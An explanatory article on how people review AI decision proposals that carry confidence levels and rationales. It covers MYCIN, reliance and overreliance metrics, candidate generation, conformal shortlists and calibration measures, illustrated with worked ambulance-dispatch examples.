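# Human review of AI decision proposals that carry confidence levels and stated reasons

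## What a decision proposal contains and how its use is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends a decision and a person has the final say. In one form, the system supplies a candidate decision (the *proposal*), an estimate of how likely it is to be right (the *confidence level*), and a short statement of reasons (the *rationale*). The confidence level can be a number or a word that stands for one, such as "likely". The person who accepts, changes or rejects the proposal is the *reviewer*.

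For example, an ambulance dispatcher may have to choose between two hospitals. A crew reports a patient whose face and right arm went slack half an hour ago. The General is nine minutes away. The University Hospital is twenty minutes away, but it has a team that can remove a clot from an artery in the brain. The dispatcher's screen shows "University Hospital, 80%" and two sentences: "The symptoms suggest a blocked large artery, and only the University Hospital can remove the clot. Driving eleven more minutes would delay treatment less than a later transfer from the General." She can accept this proposal or send the ambulance to the General.

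The example is invented, but real systems come close to it. *A Novel Artificial Intelligence–Enhanced Digital Network for Prehospital Emergency Support* describes one that selects the destination hospital based on the patient's condition and on each hospital's crowding and available treatments, which ambulance crews cannot easily check themselves. *Multi-criteria assignment problems for optimising the emergency medical services (EMS)* describes a tool that recommends assignments of patients to emergency departments and leaves the choice to the dispatcher. Dispatch is a hard test for any such tool because, as *Modeling IN out-of-hospital emergency medical services* notes, the decisions cannot wait, depend on the state of the whole system at that moment and involve a lot of uncertainty. There is little direct evidence. A scoping review, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking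 and Dispatch Operations*, found five studies of dispatch support, only one of which was a prospective randomized trial. Most of what researchers know about reviewers therefore comes from other tasks, usually with volunteers who do not do the job professionally.

### Automation, prediction and conversation

Under full automation, the software would route the ambulance and nobody would review the choice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people who receive AI advice. In every approach they describe, the person stays in control and answers for the final decision. But a dispatcher who accepts every proposal unread produces the same outcomes as automation, only more slowly, so the practical difference between human control and automation depends on what she does with the proposals.

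A prediction alone gives the reviewer less than a decision proposal does. If the AI reports a 70% chance of a blocked large artery, she still has to work out where to send the patient. A proposal recommends a hospital, which involves judging how many minutes of driving a better-equipped one is worth. She can agree with the prediction and still reject the proposal, for instance because she knows that a bridge on the route is closed.

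In an open conversation with a chatbot, the reviewer's own questions determine the answers, and she may never receive a definite proposal to accept or reject. This makes her use of the chatbot much harder to measure. Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers have mostly developed their measures on classification tasks with a known right answer and a yes-or-no response to the advice, whereas generative AI output often has no single right answer to compare it with.

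### MYCIN

The combination of proposal, confidence level and rationale is about fifty years old. In the early 1970s, a team at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on antibiotics for bacterial infections of the blood. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) describes the problem it addressed. A blood sample may show bacterial growth within 12 hours, but identifying the organism takes 24 to 48 hours or more, so the physician often has to choose a drug before knowing which organism it needs to treat.

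MYCIN used about 200 rules. One was roughly that if the patient has a primary infection of the blood, the sample comes from a normally sterile site and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is evidence of strength 0.7 that the organism is *Bacteroides*. In a sample consultation on a 55-year-old man, the program listed six possible organisms and recommended two drugs that together covered all six. The physician could then ask for the next-best therapy, reject a drug, and get a different combination. Davis and colleagues intended the program as a tool for the physician, not a replacement for his reasoning.

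The 0.7 is a *certainty factor*, part of a model that Shortliffe (1976) set out in the book version of his dissertation. Certainty factors look like probabilities, but Davis and colleagues warned that they were distinctly different. A later chapter by the MYCIN team, *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, acknowledged that most of the factors mixed probability with costs and benefits, so 0.7 can't be read as "right seven times in ten". *Pseudomonas*, for example, got extra weight because it is often deadly and resistant to the common antibiotics.

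In 1979 two members of the team, Clancey and Cooper, tested how much this mattered for the advice by rerunning ten cases with the certainty factors rounded to coarser and coarser scales. When only the values 0, 0.5 and 1 remained, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine of the ten cases, but the recommended therapy stayed the same in seven, probably because one drug covers many organisms. Ten cases are few, and the result depends a good deal on how antibiotics work. Still, it is an early demonstration that a program can make much the same proposals with much cruder numbers, so good proposals are not evidence of good confidence levels.

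MYCIN could also show the reasoning behind its questions. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, another chapter by the team, the feature began as a debugging command that displayed the rule in use. The team translated the rules into English, and Davis then developed the commands WHY and HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives an example. The program prompts the physician to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program replies that this will help determine the category of the organism. It lists three findings already established and gives the rule by which a "no" would count as evidence of strength 0.8 for one family of bacteria. The physician can then use HOW to see the basis for any of the three findings. One came from a further rule, and another from the physician himself.

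These explanations showed the physician the rules that the program was executing, so the physician could dispute any of them. Later explanations do not necessarily allow this. However, the rules did not include the reasons their conclusions followed from their conditions, so a user who did not already know the medicine had little to test them against. The team also wanted explanations for more than one purpose. The chapter argues that because physicians bear moral and legal responsibility for treatment, they must understand a recommendation and sometimes be persuaded of it. These two aims are compatible when the recommendation is right, but persuading a physician to accept a wrong one does harm.

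### The argument for the arrangement

Why should confidence levels and rationales improve decisions at all? The case for them comes down to an argument with five premises.

1. A good option is among the candidates.
2. Confidence levels separate right proposals from wrong ones.
3. The rationale gives the reviewer something sound to check.
4. The reviewer uses both to accept more right proposals and fewer wrong ones.
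5. The reviewer can do this in the time available.

Conclusion: reviewer and AI together decide better than either alone.

One of the dispatcher's two hospitals must be better than the other, but the premise about candidates fails if the best choice is a third hospital that the software left out, or treatment on the spot. The premise about confidence levels fails if the screen shows 80% for every patient. That figure may be accurate on average (good calibration), but it doesn't help her tell correct proposals from mistaken ones (no discrimination).

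She can check only part of her two-sentence rationale. She can confirm in seconds, from a list on the wall, that only the University Hospital removes clots, but she can't check from her desk whether the symptoms point to a large artery. If they don't, the accurate claim about the hospital will only make the proposal look better.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that the reviewer makes good use of what she sees. That premise is about human behavior, so no improvement to the software can guarantee it. She may ignore a reliable confidence level, or assume a rationale is accurate because it is well written. The time limit makes good use of the proposal harder, because the crew does not know where to drive while she is checking.

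A reviewer can decide better with the AI than without it and still decide worse than the AI alone. Suppose the dispatcher alone chooses the right hospital 70 times in 100, the AI alone 80 times, and the two together 78 times. She makes eight more right decisions with the AI's help, but two fewer than the AI would make without her review. Showing that the AI improves her decisions is enough where law or professional duty requires a person to decide, because the AI can't decide alone there. Anyone who defends human review on the ground that it produces better decisions needs to show that the reviewer and the AI together also do better than the AI alone. Meta-analyses of human-AI teams test the two claims separately for this reason.

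### Counting what the reviewer does

Measuring how a reviewer uses proposals requires knowing whether each proposal was right and whether she followed it. *Reliance* is the share of all proposals that she follows. *Overreliance* is the share of wrong proposals that she follows, and *underreliance* is the share of right proposals that she rejects. *Complementarity* means that the reviewer and the AI together decide better than either does alone.

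Suppose the dispatcher sees 100 proposals, of which 80 are right. At first the screen shows only the proposal and its confidence level, and she follows 76 of the right proposals and 14 of the wrong ones. Since there are only two hospitals, rejecting a wrong proposal means choosing the right hospital, so she gets 76 + 6 = 82 decisions right. Later the software also shows rationales. On another 100 proposals, again with 80 right, she follows 79 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones, so she gets 79 + 2 = 81 decisions right.

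| | Proposal and confidence level | With a rationale added |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals followed (of 80) | 76 | 79 |
| Wrong proposals followed (of 20) | 14 | 18 |
| Reliance | 90% | 97% |
| Overreliance | 70% | 90% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 1.25% |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 82 | 81 |

The rationales led the reviewer to accept seven proposals she would otherwise have rejected, of which three were right and four were wrong. Her reliance therefore rose and her accuracy fell. An evaluation that reported only reliance, or only underreliance, would make this look like a success.

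The same arithmetic gives the condition for beating the AI. Write *p* for the share of proposals that are right, *o* for overreliance and *u* for underreliance. In two-way choices the share of right decisions is

*p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*),

and this exceeds *p*, the accuracy of the AI alone, exactly when

(1 − *p*)(1 − *o*) > *pu*.

To do better than the AI alone, the reviewer must correct more wrong proposals than she overturns right ones. Without rationales, the dispatcher corrects six wrong proposals and overturns four right ones, so she gets two more decisions right than the AI. With rationales, she corrects two and overturns one, so she gets one more right than the AI. If she would get 70 right unaided, both versions show complementarity, although she gets one fewer right with rationales.

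The condition becomes harder to meet as the AI improves. Suppose the dispatcher still rejects 5% of right proposals and 30% of wrong ones, but the software improves until 95 of 100 proposals are right. Together they now get about 92 right, three fewer than the software alone. To break even while still rejecting 5% of right proposals, she would have to reject 95% of the wrong ones. The weaker conclusion still holds, since 92 is far above the 70 she gets right unaided, but the stronger one is false. Premise 4 of the argument, as it stands, is therefore too weak for the conclusion drawn from it. Accepting more right proposals and fewer wrong ones than before improves the results, but not necessarily by enough to beat the AI.

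None of this distinguishes following a proposal from being influenced by it. The dispatcher may accept a wrong proposal because she would have made the same mistake herself. To check for this, experimenters ask people for their own answer before showing them the proposal (a decision-first procedure), as 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis did. The review credits Schemmer and colleagues with two measures based on this procedure. *Relative AI reliance* is how often a person who starts out wrong switches to the AI's answer when the AI is right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often a person who starts out right keeps their answer when the AI is wrong.

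These measures give a somewhat different picture of the dispatcher. Suppose the proposal is right in 60 of her 70 unaided successes and wrong in the other 10, and that she never abandons an answer on which she and the AI agree. Before the rationales, she switches to the AI's answer in 16 of the 20 cases where it could correct her and keeps her own in 6 of the 10 where it could mislead her. She follows 14 wrong proposals, but she would have made 10 of those mistakes anyway, so the AI caused only four. After the rationales, she switches in 19 of 20 cases and keeps her own answer in 2 of 10. Her relative self-reliance falls from 60% to 20%, a much sharper loss of her ability to defend a right answer than the rise in overreliance from 70% to 90% suggests.

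The simple counts also assume that there are only two options. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two people sorting images into 1,000 possible classes with an AI whose explanations let both of them tell perfectly when it is right. Both follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, so both have nearly perfect reliance, but one reaches 82% accuracy and the other 55%. The gap must come from what they choose after rejecting a proposal, since 998 of the 999 remaining classes are also wrong. Fok and Weld conclude that researchers should judge a human-AI team by its overall performance, with complementarity as the ideal. That seems right for judging the team, but researchers still need the counts of wrong proposals followed and right ones rejected, because accuracy alone cannot show what went wrong.

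Researchers have not always measured both overreliance and underreliance. Among the 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis found 13 that reported overreliance and eight that reported underreliance. Underreliance can be as harmful as overreliance. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, which could cause a preventable death. Remedies for one error can also increase the other. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites experiments in which explanations that argued for and against an answer reduced overreliance but increased underreliance.

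### Why trust ratings are not enough

It would be much cheaper to ask dispatchers how far they trust the software. Many experimenters have done something like this, and the answers have some value, but they measure another thing. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, follow an older distinction by Lee and See: trust is an attitude, and researchers get at it with questionnaires, while reliance is a behavior that they can observe. (XAI is explainable AI, the field that tries to make the workings of AI systems understandable to people.)

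The evidence is harder to interpret because studies have used "trust" to mean both behavior and attitude. Scharowski and colleagues compared two experiments. Lai and Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones and reported that explanations increased trust, measured as the percentage of machine predictions that people followed. Cheng and colleagues showed people how an algorithm for university admissions worked and reported no effect on trust, measured as a score on a survey. The two results may not contradict each other, because the experiments measured different things.

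How much people trust an automated aid can differ from how much they rely on it. Scharowski and colleagues cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also affect reliance. For example, a dispatcher with four calls waiting may accept a proposal from software they distrust.

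*Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment on conversational AI, found a modest connection between participants' trust in the AI and their final decisions. Participants approved or rejected an expert opinion before and after an exchange with an AI, and in every condition between 38% and 44% of them moved from approval to rejection. Of the dimensions of trust in the questionnaire, only trust in the AI's competence predicted the final decision, with a coefficient of 0.21, compared with 0.48 for the participant's initial position.

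Even if every rise in trust brought an equal rise in reliance, trust ratings would not measure good use, because reliance does not measure it either. In the worked example, the dispatcher followed more proposals but made fewer right decisions, so trust ratings that tracked her reliance exactly would have risen as her decisions got worse. Raees and Papangelis also point out that a person may trust a system highly because it agrees with her, though agreement does not show whether either of them is right.

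A trust rating might still serve as a warning sign. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesizes that when people report high trust after one problem, they are more likely to accept a wrong recommendation on the next, and when they report low trust, they are more likely to reject a right one. If so, software could respond to a rating before the next mistake. But testing this hypothesis requires counting which proposals people followed and which of those were wrong, so ratings can supplement these counts but not replace them.

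## How an AI generates candidate decisions and what its confidence refers to

Before the dispatcher's screen can show "University Hospital, 80%", the software has to complete about seven steps. It states the decision and its constraints, generates several candidates, removes duplicates, predicts each candidate's outcomes, judges how good those outcomes are, ranks the candidates, and finally presents one or more of them or abstains. An early mistake carries through to the end. If the best hospital is not among the candidates, the proposal will be wrong even if the forecasts and ranking are perfect. Real systems usually perform only some of the steps and take the rest from the user or the developer, so different systems fail at different steps.

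### Generating the candidates

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a system that drafts military courses of action (plans that give every unit a task) for a commander to choose from and refine. The prompt to the language model, GPT-4 Turbo, contains the mission, the terrain, the position of every unit on both sides and extracts from military doctrine. It also requires the model to give every friendly unit one of two commands, either to move to a point and fight whatever is on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit.

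These constraints let a computer execute the plan, but they exclude options. Each unit keeps its first order until the battle ends or a new plan replaces the old one, so the model can't propose that the tanks wait for the aircraft to finish before they cross the river. In simulated battles, COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than methods that could issue new orders throughout the battle, and Goecks and Waytowich think this restriction may be the reason.

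To get several candidates, a developer can ask for all of them in one prompt or run the same prompt repeatedly with some randomness. Either way, the candidates are often nearly identical, because a plan that was probable on the first run is still probable on the second. Goecks and Waytowich tried to prevent this by instructing the model to explain why each plan is feasible, acceptable in its risks, suitable for the mission and significantly different from the others. However, the model can claim differences that don't exist. Their experiment did not test how well the instruction works, since its prompt asked for a single plan.

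Software should identify duplicates by comparing the actions that candidates propose rather than their wording. "University Hospital by the ring road" and "University Hospital for clot removal" are worded differently but send the patient to the same place. "The General" and "the General, then transfer" are worded similarly but are different treatments. Duplicates also distort confidence levels. If the model divides 100% among its candidates and lists the University Hospital twice, it may give each entry 40% and the General 20%, although the University Hospital should have 80%.

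A missing option is harder to notice than a duplicate, because nothing on the screen points to it. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents a decision assistant that chooses from a list of options the user supplies. A farmer who asks which of seven fruits to plant will get one of the seven as an answer, even if almonds would earn more. A language model that writes the list itself may include almonds, but it can't show that its list is complete either. The reviewer is often the only safeguard, and she has to think of the missing option herself.

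### Predicting and valuing the outcomes

DeLLMa's main contribution is making a language model follow classical decision theory in the later steps. First the model names the unknown factors that matter to the farmer, such as the weather or demand, and a few plausible values for each. It then rates how likely each value is on a six-step scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and ordinary code converts the ratings into probabilities. Ten factors with three values each would give 59,049 possible states of the world, so the code samples from them.

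The code treats the factors as independent. This keeps the calculation simple, but the factors are often related. A drought, for instance, can reduce the harvest and raise the price. A forecast that leaves out this connection will include too many years with a poor harvest and a low price.

Next, the software needs a value for each combination of an action and a state, such as "plant pears, and demand falls". Such values are hard to write down directly, so DeLLMa has the model rank batches of combinations by how well they serve the user's goal. A standard statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the rankings into a score *u* for each combination. It fits the scores so that combination *i* beats combination *j* with probability

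exp(*uᵢ*) / (exp(*uᵢ*) + exp(*uⱼ*)).

The expected utility of planting pears is the average score of pears across the sampled states, and DeLLMa recommends the fruit with the highest average.

Liu and colleagues tested the procedure on 120 problems, one for every combination of two or more of the seven fruits. The model read a US government report from September 2021, and the right answer was the fruit with the highest price times yield in the following year. DeLLMa with GPT-4 chose correctly in 73.3% of the problems, compared with 33.3% for OpenAI's o1-preview when asked the question directly. In a similar test with seven stocks, the figures were 64.2% and 35.0%. When the list of options was long, simpler ways of prompting GPT-4 often did worse than random guessing, because the model repeated the report's sentiment instead of considering what might change.

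These results are weaker evidence than the number of problems (120) suggests. All of the fruit problems use the same seven fruits and the same year, and the best fruit appears in 63 of them. A method that happened to rank that fruit first would get more than half of the problems right, however it ranked the other six. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and a current model may need less help.

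In a check similar to Clancey and Cooper's rounding of MYCIN's certainty factors, Liu and colleagues replaced the forecasts with a uniform distribution, which treats every value as equally likely. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 60.0% to 58.3% (the starting point is lower here because this comparison used smaller samples). Claude 3's accuracy fell from 40.8% to 32.5%. So the forecast probabilities contributed little to the choice of fruit, at least for GPT-4.

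The values can be wrong even when the forecasts are right. Liu and colleagues compared the models' preferences between pairs of outcomes with their own and found agreement of 65% to 70%, fairly close to the 77.5% between human annotators. But the annotators judged by the goal in the prompt, so the comparison does not show whether that goal is what the user cares about. A farmer with a large loan, for example, may care more about surviving a bad year than about the highest average revenue.

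The score in the COA-GPT experiment shows how much can depend on such a choice. A plan gained 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and lost 10 for each friendly unit lost, so trading one for one left the score unchanged. The best version of COA-GPT came within 3.4% of a human expert's average score. The expert, who could give orders throughout the battle, had the fewest friendly losses. A commander who values one friendly unit as much as two enemy units would see a wider gap between COA-GPT and the expert.

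Where people differ in their values, a model that suits most of them can still be wrong for a particular user. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) had language models decide whether phone apps should get access to things like the camera or the user's location, and compared the results with 14,682 decisions by smartphone users. The models matched the majority's choice in up to 86% of the tasks but agreed with some individuals in as few as 27%.

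One way to improve agreement is to tell the model what the user wants. When the model was given participants' short statements of their privacy preferences, agreement generally rose, in some cases to 100%, but for some participants it fell. People describe their preferences incompletely and don't always act on them. A person's first choice is also an imperfect standard. When participants saw the model's decision and reason in cases where it had disagreed with them, they preferred its decision 49% of the time. Some of them had probably overlooked something, and others may simply have found the reason persuasive.

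### Ranking the candidates or abstaining

Once each candidate has probabilities and values, ranking is arithmetic. Suppose option A succeeds with probability 0.9 and is worth 50 if it does. Option B succeeds with probability 0.6 and is worth 100. A failure is worth nothing in either case. The expected values are

- A: 0.9 × 50 = 45
- B: 0.6 × 100 = 60

so B ranks first.

This ranking depends on the values as much as on the probabilities. If the reviewer thinks a success with B is worth only 70, its expected value is 42 and she should choose A. (The two options have equal expected value when a success with B is worth 75.) She can therefore accept every fact the software relies on and still reach a different decision. She may also have a good reason not to decide by expected value, for instance if she can't risk a failure.

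*COOPA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a written problem into a mathematical model for an optimization program to solve. Each candidate is a version of that model, and solving the selected one produces the decision. A language model writes a first candidate, scores its parameters, variables, objective and constraints separately from 0 to 100, and explains each score. It then writes a second and a third candidate with the earlier attempts and their scores in the prompt, so that it can revise the weak parts. The system selects the candidate whose lowest score is highest, rather than ranking by expected value, because one bad part can ruin an otherwise good model.

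In one example, a factory has to assign five workers to the five stations of an assembly line. Each worker can handle a different number of pieces a minute at each station. The first candidate maximized the sum of the five rates, which is a mistake because the line can't run faster than its slowest station. The language model gave this objective 30 points and everything else at least 95, and it explained the error correctly. Its next attempt maximized the rate of the slowest station, and the lowest score was 90. The last attempt made small refinements that raised the lowest score to 95. The selected candidate gave the right answer of 5 pieces a minute, whereas the first would have reported 28.

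The example also shows how an error in the model can leave the decision unchanged. In the factory's table, the assignment with the highest sum is also the one whose slowest station is fastest, so the faulty candidate would have put every worker in the right place and misstated only the output. That is luck, because two stations running at 10 and 1 have a higher sum than two running at 4 and 4 but make a much slower line.

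Selecting among three candidates instead of using the first raised average accuracy from 61.8% to 64.8% across three sets of problems and eight language models. The selection improved the result in 181 cases and worsened it in 95. The weakest model gained most (8.9 percentage points) and the strongest, GPT-5.2, gained nothing. This suggests that scoring and revising its own work helps a model mainly when its first attempts contain many errors that it can recognize. The procedure is also slow. In one comparison, it took an average of 201 seconds per problem, against 61 for a simpler system, a delay that would be acceptable in a factory but not in an ambulance. Li, Xu and colleagues did not test whether the scores help a person find mistakes.

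The last step is to decide whether to present anything. Groschupp and colleagues suggest letting the model decide cases where its confidence is high and passing uncertain ones to the user. This works only if higher confidence goes with fewer mistakes, and that relationship weakens as the number of candidates grows. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had language models pick the response that people preferred out of 5, 10 or 20. To test whether agreement with people rose steadily with the confidence threshold, they measured the share of threshold pairs in which the higher threshold gave lower agreement, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. For a model with 120 billion parameters choosing among summaries, this share rose from 0.11 with five candidates to 0.30 with twenty. For a small model choosing among chatbot answers, it reached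 0.46.

Part of the explanation is that the probabilities have to add up to 100%. With twenty candidates, even the best one may get only a small share, and small differences between shares can easily be noise. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that a good one is among them, but it also makes it harder to tell from the confidence levels which one it is.

### Three things a percentage can refer to

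The number in "Option B, 60%" could be the AI's confidence that B will succeed, that B is the best candidate, or that an expert would choose B. The same software could correctly display very different numbers for these three claims.

In the example, the probability of success is 90% for A and 60% for B. The probability that B is the better candidate depends on how uncertain the software's estimates are. Taking A's numbers as given, B is better if its true chance of success is above 45%, since 0.45 × 100 = 45. Suppose the 60% estimate comes from only about ten past cases, and the software calculates an 85% chance that the true figure is above 45%. Suppose also that seven out of ten experts would choose A, perhaps because people blame them for failures.

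| What the percentage refers to | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| The action will succeed | 90% | 60% |
| It is the better candidate | 15% | 85% |
| An expert would choose it | 70% | 30% |

A reviewer who sees only the probabilities of success will probably choose A and lose 15 points of expected value. The display would be especially confusing if the software ranked options by expected value but showed the probability of success beside each one, because B, at 60%, would appear above A, at 90%. The reviewer might reasonably take this for a fault and overrule a correct proposal.

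The previous section counted a proposal as right if it named the better option. B fails 40 times in 100, but those failures do not make it a wrong proposal. A reviewer who counts every failure as a mistake by the software will come to distrust good proposals.

Each claim also calls for a different test. Researchers can test a probability of success by following up the actions that people took. They can test whether an option was better than the alternative only if they know how the alternative would have turned out. Liu and colleagues could find this out because the government publishes prices and yields for all seven fruits. A dispatcher who sends a patient to the University Hospital never learns how the patient would have fared at the General. Researchers can easily test whether an expert would choose an option by asking experts, but a high score shows only that the AI agrees with them,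 including on any mistakes they share.

Existing systems differ in what their confidence scores refer to. In the experiments by Li, Zhou and colleagues, confidence refers to what people would choose, which makes sense for a matter of taste such as the better of two summaries. In COOPA, a score of 95 means that the mathematical model appears to match the written problem, but a model that matches the problem can still recommend an action with a modest chance of success. Nobody can judge whether a confidence score is accurate before settling what it refers to.

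### How many candidates to show

The software can give the reviewer a shortlist to choose from instead of only its first choice. The simplest version always shows the same number of options, say the top three. This wastes her time when the answer is obvious and may leave out the right option when the case is hard. *Conformal prediction* varies the length of the list so that it contains the right answer at a rate the developer chooses in advance.

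The method needs a model that gives each option a probability, and past cases with known right answers. For each past case, it computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. A high score means the model did badly. If there are *n* past cases and the developer accepts a miss rate of *α*, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest. For a new case, the method lists every option whose own score (1 minus its probability) is no higher than the threshold.

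For example, take nine past ambulance cases and a target of 80%. The model gave the right hospital these probabilities:

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10.

The scores are therefore 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.70, and the list will include every hospital with a probability of at least 0.30. The dispatcher sees one name if the model now gives three hospitals probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and two names if it gives them 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20.

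This works because the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth among all ten scores, provided the case is of the same kind as the nine old ones. In eight of those ranks the score is no higher than the threshold, so the right hospital is on the list 80% of the time. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a bad model produces longer lists.

However, the guarantee holds only on average over all cases, so it may fail badly for one kind of patient. If three quarters of the cases are easy and their lists contain the right hospital 95% of the time, the lists for the hard cases could contain it only 35% of the time and the average would still be 80%. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, which stops being true when a hospital closes its stroke unit. It covers only the options the model considers, so it doesn't help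 when the right hospital isn't among them. It also requires past cases with known right answers, which dispatchers rarely have.

A list can also be empty, for instance if four hospitals get about 25% each in the example above. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) let people choose from all the options when the list is empty, so the system in effect abstains.

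A system can combine a shortlist with a single proposal. Li, Zhou and colleagues first build a conformal shortlist and then either pick one candidate from it or abstain. Confidence was a much better guide within the shortlist, where the share of thresholds in the wrong order stayed below 0.1 even when the original list had twenty candidates. If the shortlist contains the preferred answer 90% of the time and the pick from it is right 90% of the time, the guarantee for the final choice is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. This guarantee also assumes that the shortlist does not miss the answer more often when confidence is high. The data supported this assumption, but no theorem ensures it.

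### Experiments with shortlists

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomized trial of whether shortlists help people decide. Online participants did one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs taken from odd angles, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. Some got no help, some always got the model's top three answers, and some got a conformal list. Everyone practised on 20 examples first, and the participants with lists also learned how often the lists contained the right answer.

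To make the comparison fair, Cresswell and colleagues measured how often the top three answers included the right one and aimed for the same rate with the conformal lists. In the test, the conformal lists included the right answer slightly less often, but they were shorter.

| Task | Options | Model's first choice right | Top three contain the answer | Conformal list contains the answer | Average length of conformal list |
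|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 10 | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names | 10 | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

People were more accurate with conformal lists than with the top three in all three tasks, and each difference was statistically significant. Lists did not always make people faster than they were without help.

Cresswell and colleagues attribute the gain to the varying length of the lists, which conveys information about the model's uncertainty. A list of five names, for example, suggests less confidence than a list of one. That is plausible, but the conformal lists were also shorter on average, and a shorter list has fewer wrong options to choose from. The trial can't fully separate these explanations. A comparison with lists of the same average length whose size varied at random would help.

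Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez provide independent evidence that length matters. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 participants, who sorted 1,200 images into 16 categories using lists of every length the method could produce. Participants did better with shorter lists, as long as the list contained the right answer and the image was not too easy.

The experiment also compared a version in which participants had to choose from the list with one in which they could also select "Other" and name a different category. Participants were more accurate when they had to choose from the list, at all the settings that performed reasonably well. This restriction guarantees an error when the list lacks the right answer, but participants who were free to leave the list probably often did so when it contained the answer, and made more errors this way than they avoided.

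People choosing from a shortlist still have to be right more often than the classifier alone. Participants without help were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. If people must choose from a list that contains the right answer 95% of the time, they have to pick that answer in at least 89.3% of those cases to match the classifier (0.848 / 0.95 = 0.893). A shorter list makes picking easier but omits the right answer more often, so the developer has to find the best setting by experiment. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez designed an algorithm that does this efficiently while people use the system.

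Neither experiment compared a shortlist with a single recommendation. An earlier study by Babbar and colleagues did, but Cresswell and colleagues object that the experimenters picked images by hand, some of them to highlight cases in which the model's first choice was wrong. That selection favors the list, and it also breaks the assumption behind the conformal guarantee, because the test images no longer resemble the calibration images. There is decent evidence that conformal lists are better than fixed lists of three, but these experiments do not show that either is better than a single recommendation.

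The result about forced choice may not apply to dispatch. The volunteers and the classifier looked at the same images, so the volunteers rarely knew anything that would justify choosing something outside the list. A dispatcher may know that a bridge is closed or that the clot-removal team is already operating on someone else. Software that forced her to choose from its list would prevent her from acting on this knowledge or rejecting all of its proposals.

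## How confidence levels are produced and tested

Once developers have defined the percentage on the dispatcher's screen as the probability that the proposal is right, they can test it on past cases. *Calibration* is how closely confidence levels match the share of proposals that are right. With perfect calibration, proposals marked 80% are right 80% of the time. *Discrimination* is the degree to which right proposals get higher confidence levels than wrong ones.

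Two calibrated systems can be equally accurate but differ in how much their confidence levels help the dispatcher decide which proposals to check. For example, systems A and B each make 100 proposals. A marks all of them 70%, and 70 are right. B marks 50 proposals 90%, of which 45 are right, and the other 50 proposals 50%, of which 25 are right. If the dispatcher has time to check 50 proposals, she can choose the ones that B marked 50% and cover 25 of its 30 mistakes. A gives every proposal the same confidence level, so she has to choose at random and will cover about 15.

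### Scoring confidence levels

The *Brier score* reflects both properties in one number. It is the average squared difference between the confidence level *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right proposal and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)².

Zero is perfect. The two systems score

- A: (70 × 0.3² + 30 × 0.7²) / 100 = 0.21
- B: (45 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9² + 50 × 0.5²) / 100 = 0.17

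so B is better.

Exaggeration can't improve the expected score. Suppose a proposal's true chance of being right is *q* and the system states *p*. The expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on *p*, so the score is lowest when *p* = *q*. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*. The plain distance between *p* and *y* lacks this property. If the true chance is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected distance of 0.42, while stating 100% gives only 0.30.

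Brier scores are hard to compare across tasks because the formula's term *q*(1 − *q*) is small whenever the answers are nearly certain. A system that is right 95% of the time and gives every answer 95% confidence scores 0.0475, much better than B, although its confidence levels don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures calibration alone. Researchers sort the proposals into bins by confidence level, often ten of equal width. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right proposals, and then they average the gaps, weighted by the number of proposals *n_b* in each bin:

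ECE = Σ (*n_b*/*n*) |accuracy in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|.

A and B both have an ECE of zero, so ECE doesn't reflect the difference that matters to the dispatcher. ECE also depends on where the bin boundaries are set. Suppose a system gives 50 proposals a confidence of 62%, and 35 of them are right. It gives another 50 a confidence of 68%, and 30 of them are right. With one bin from 60% to 70%, average confidence and accuracy are both 65%, and the ECE is zero. With a boundary at 65%, the ECE is 0.08.

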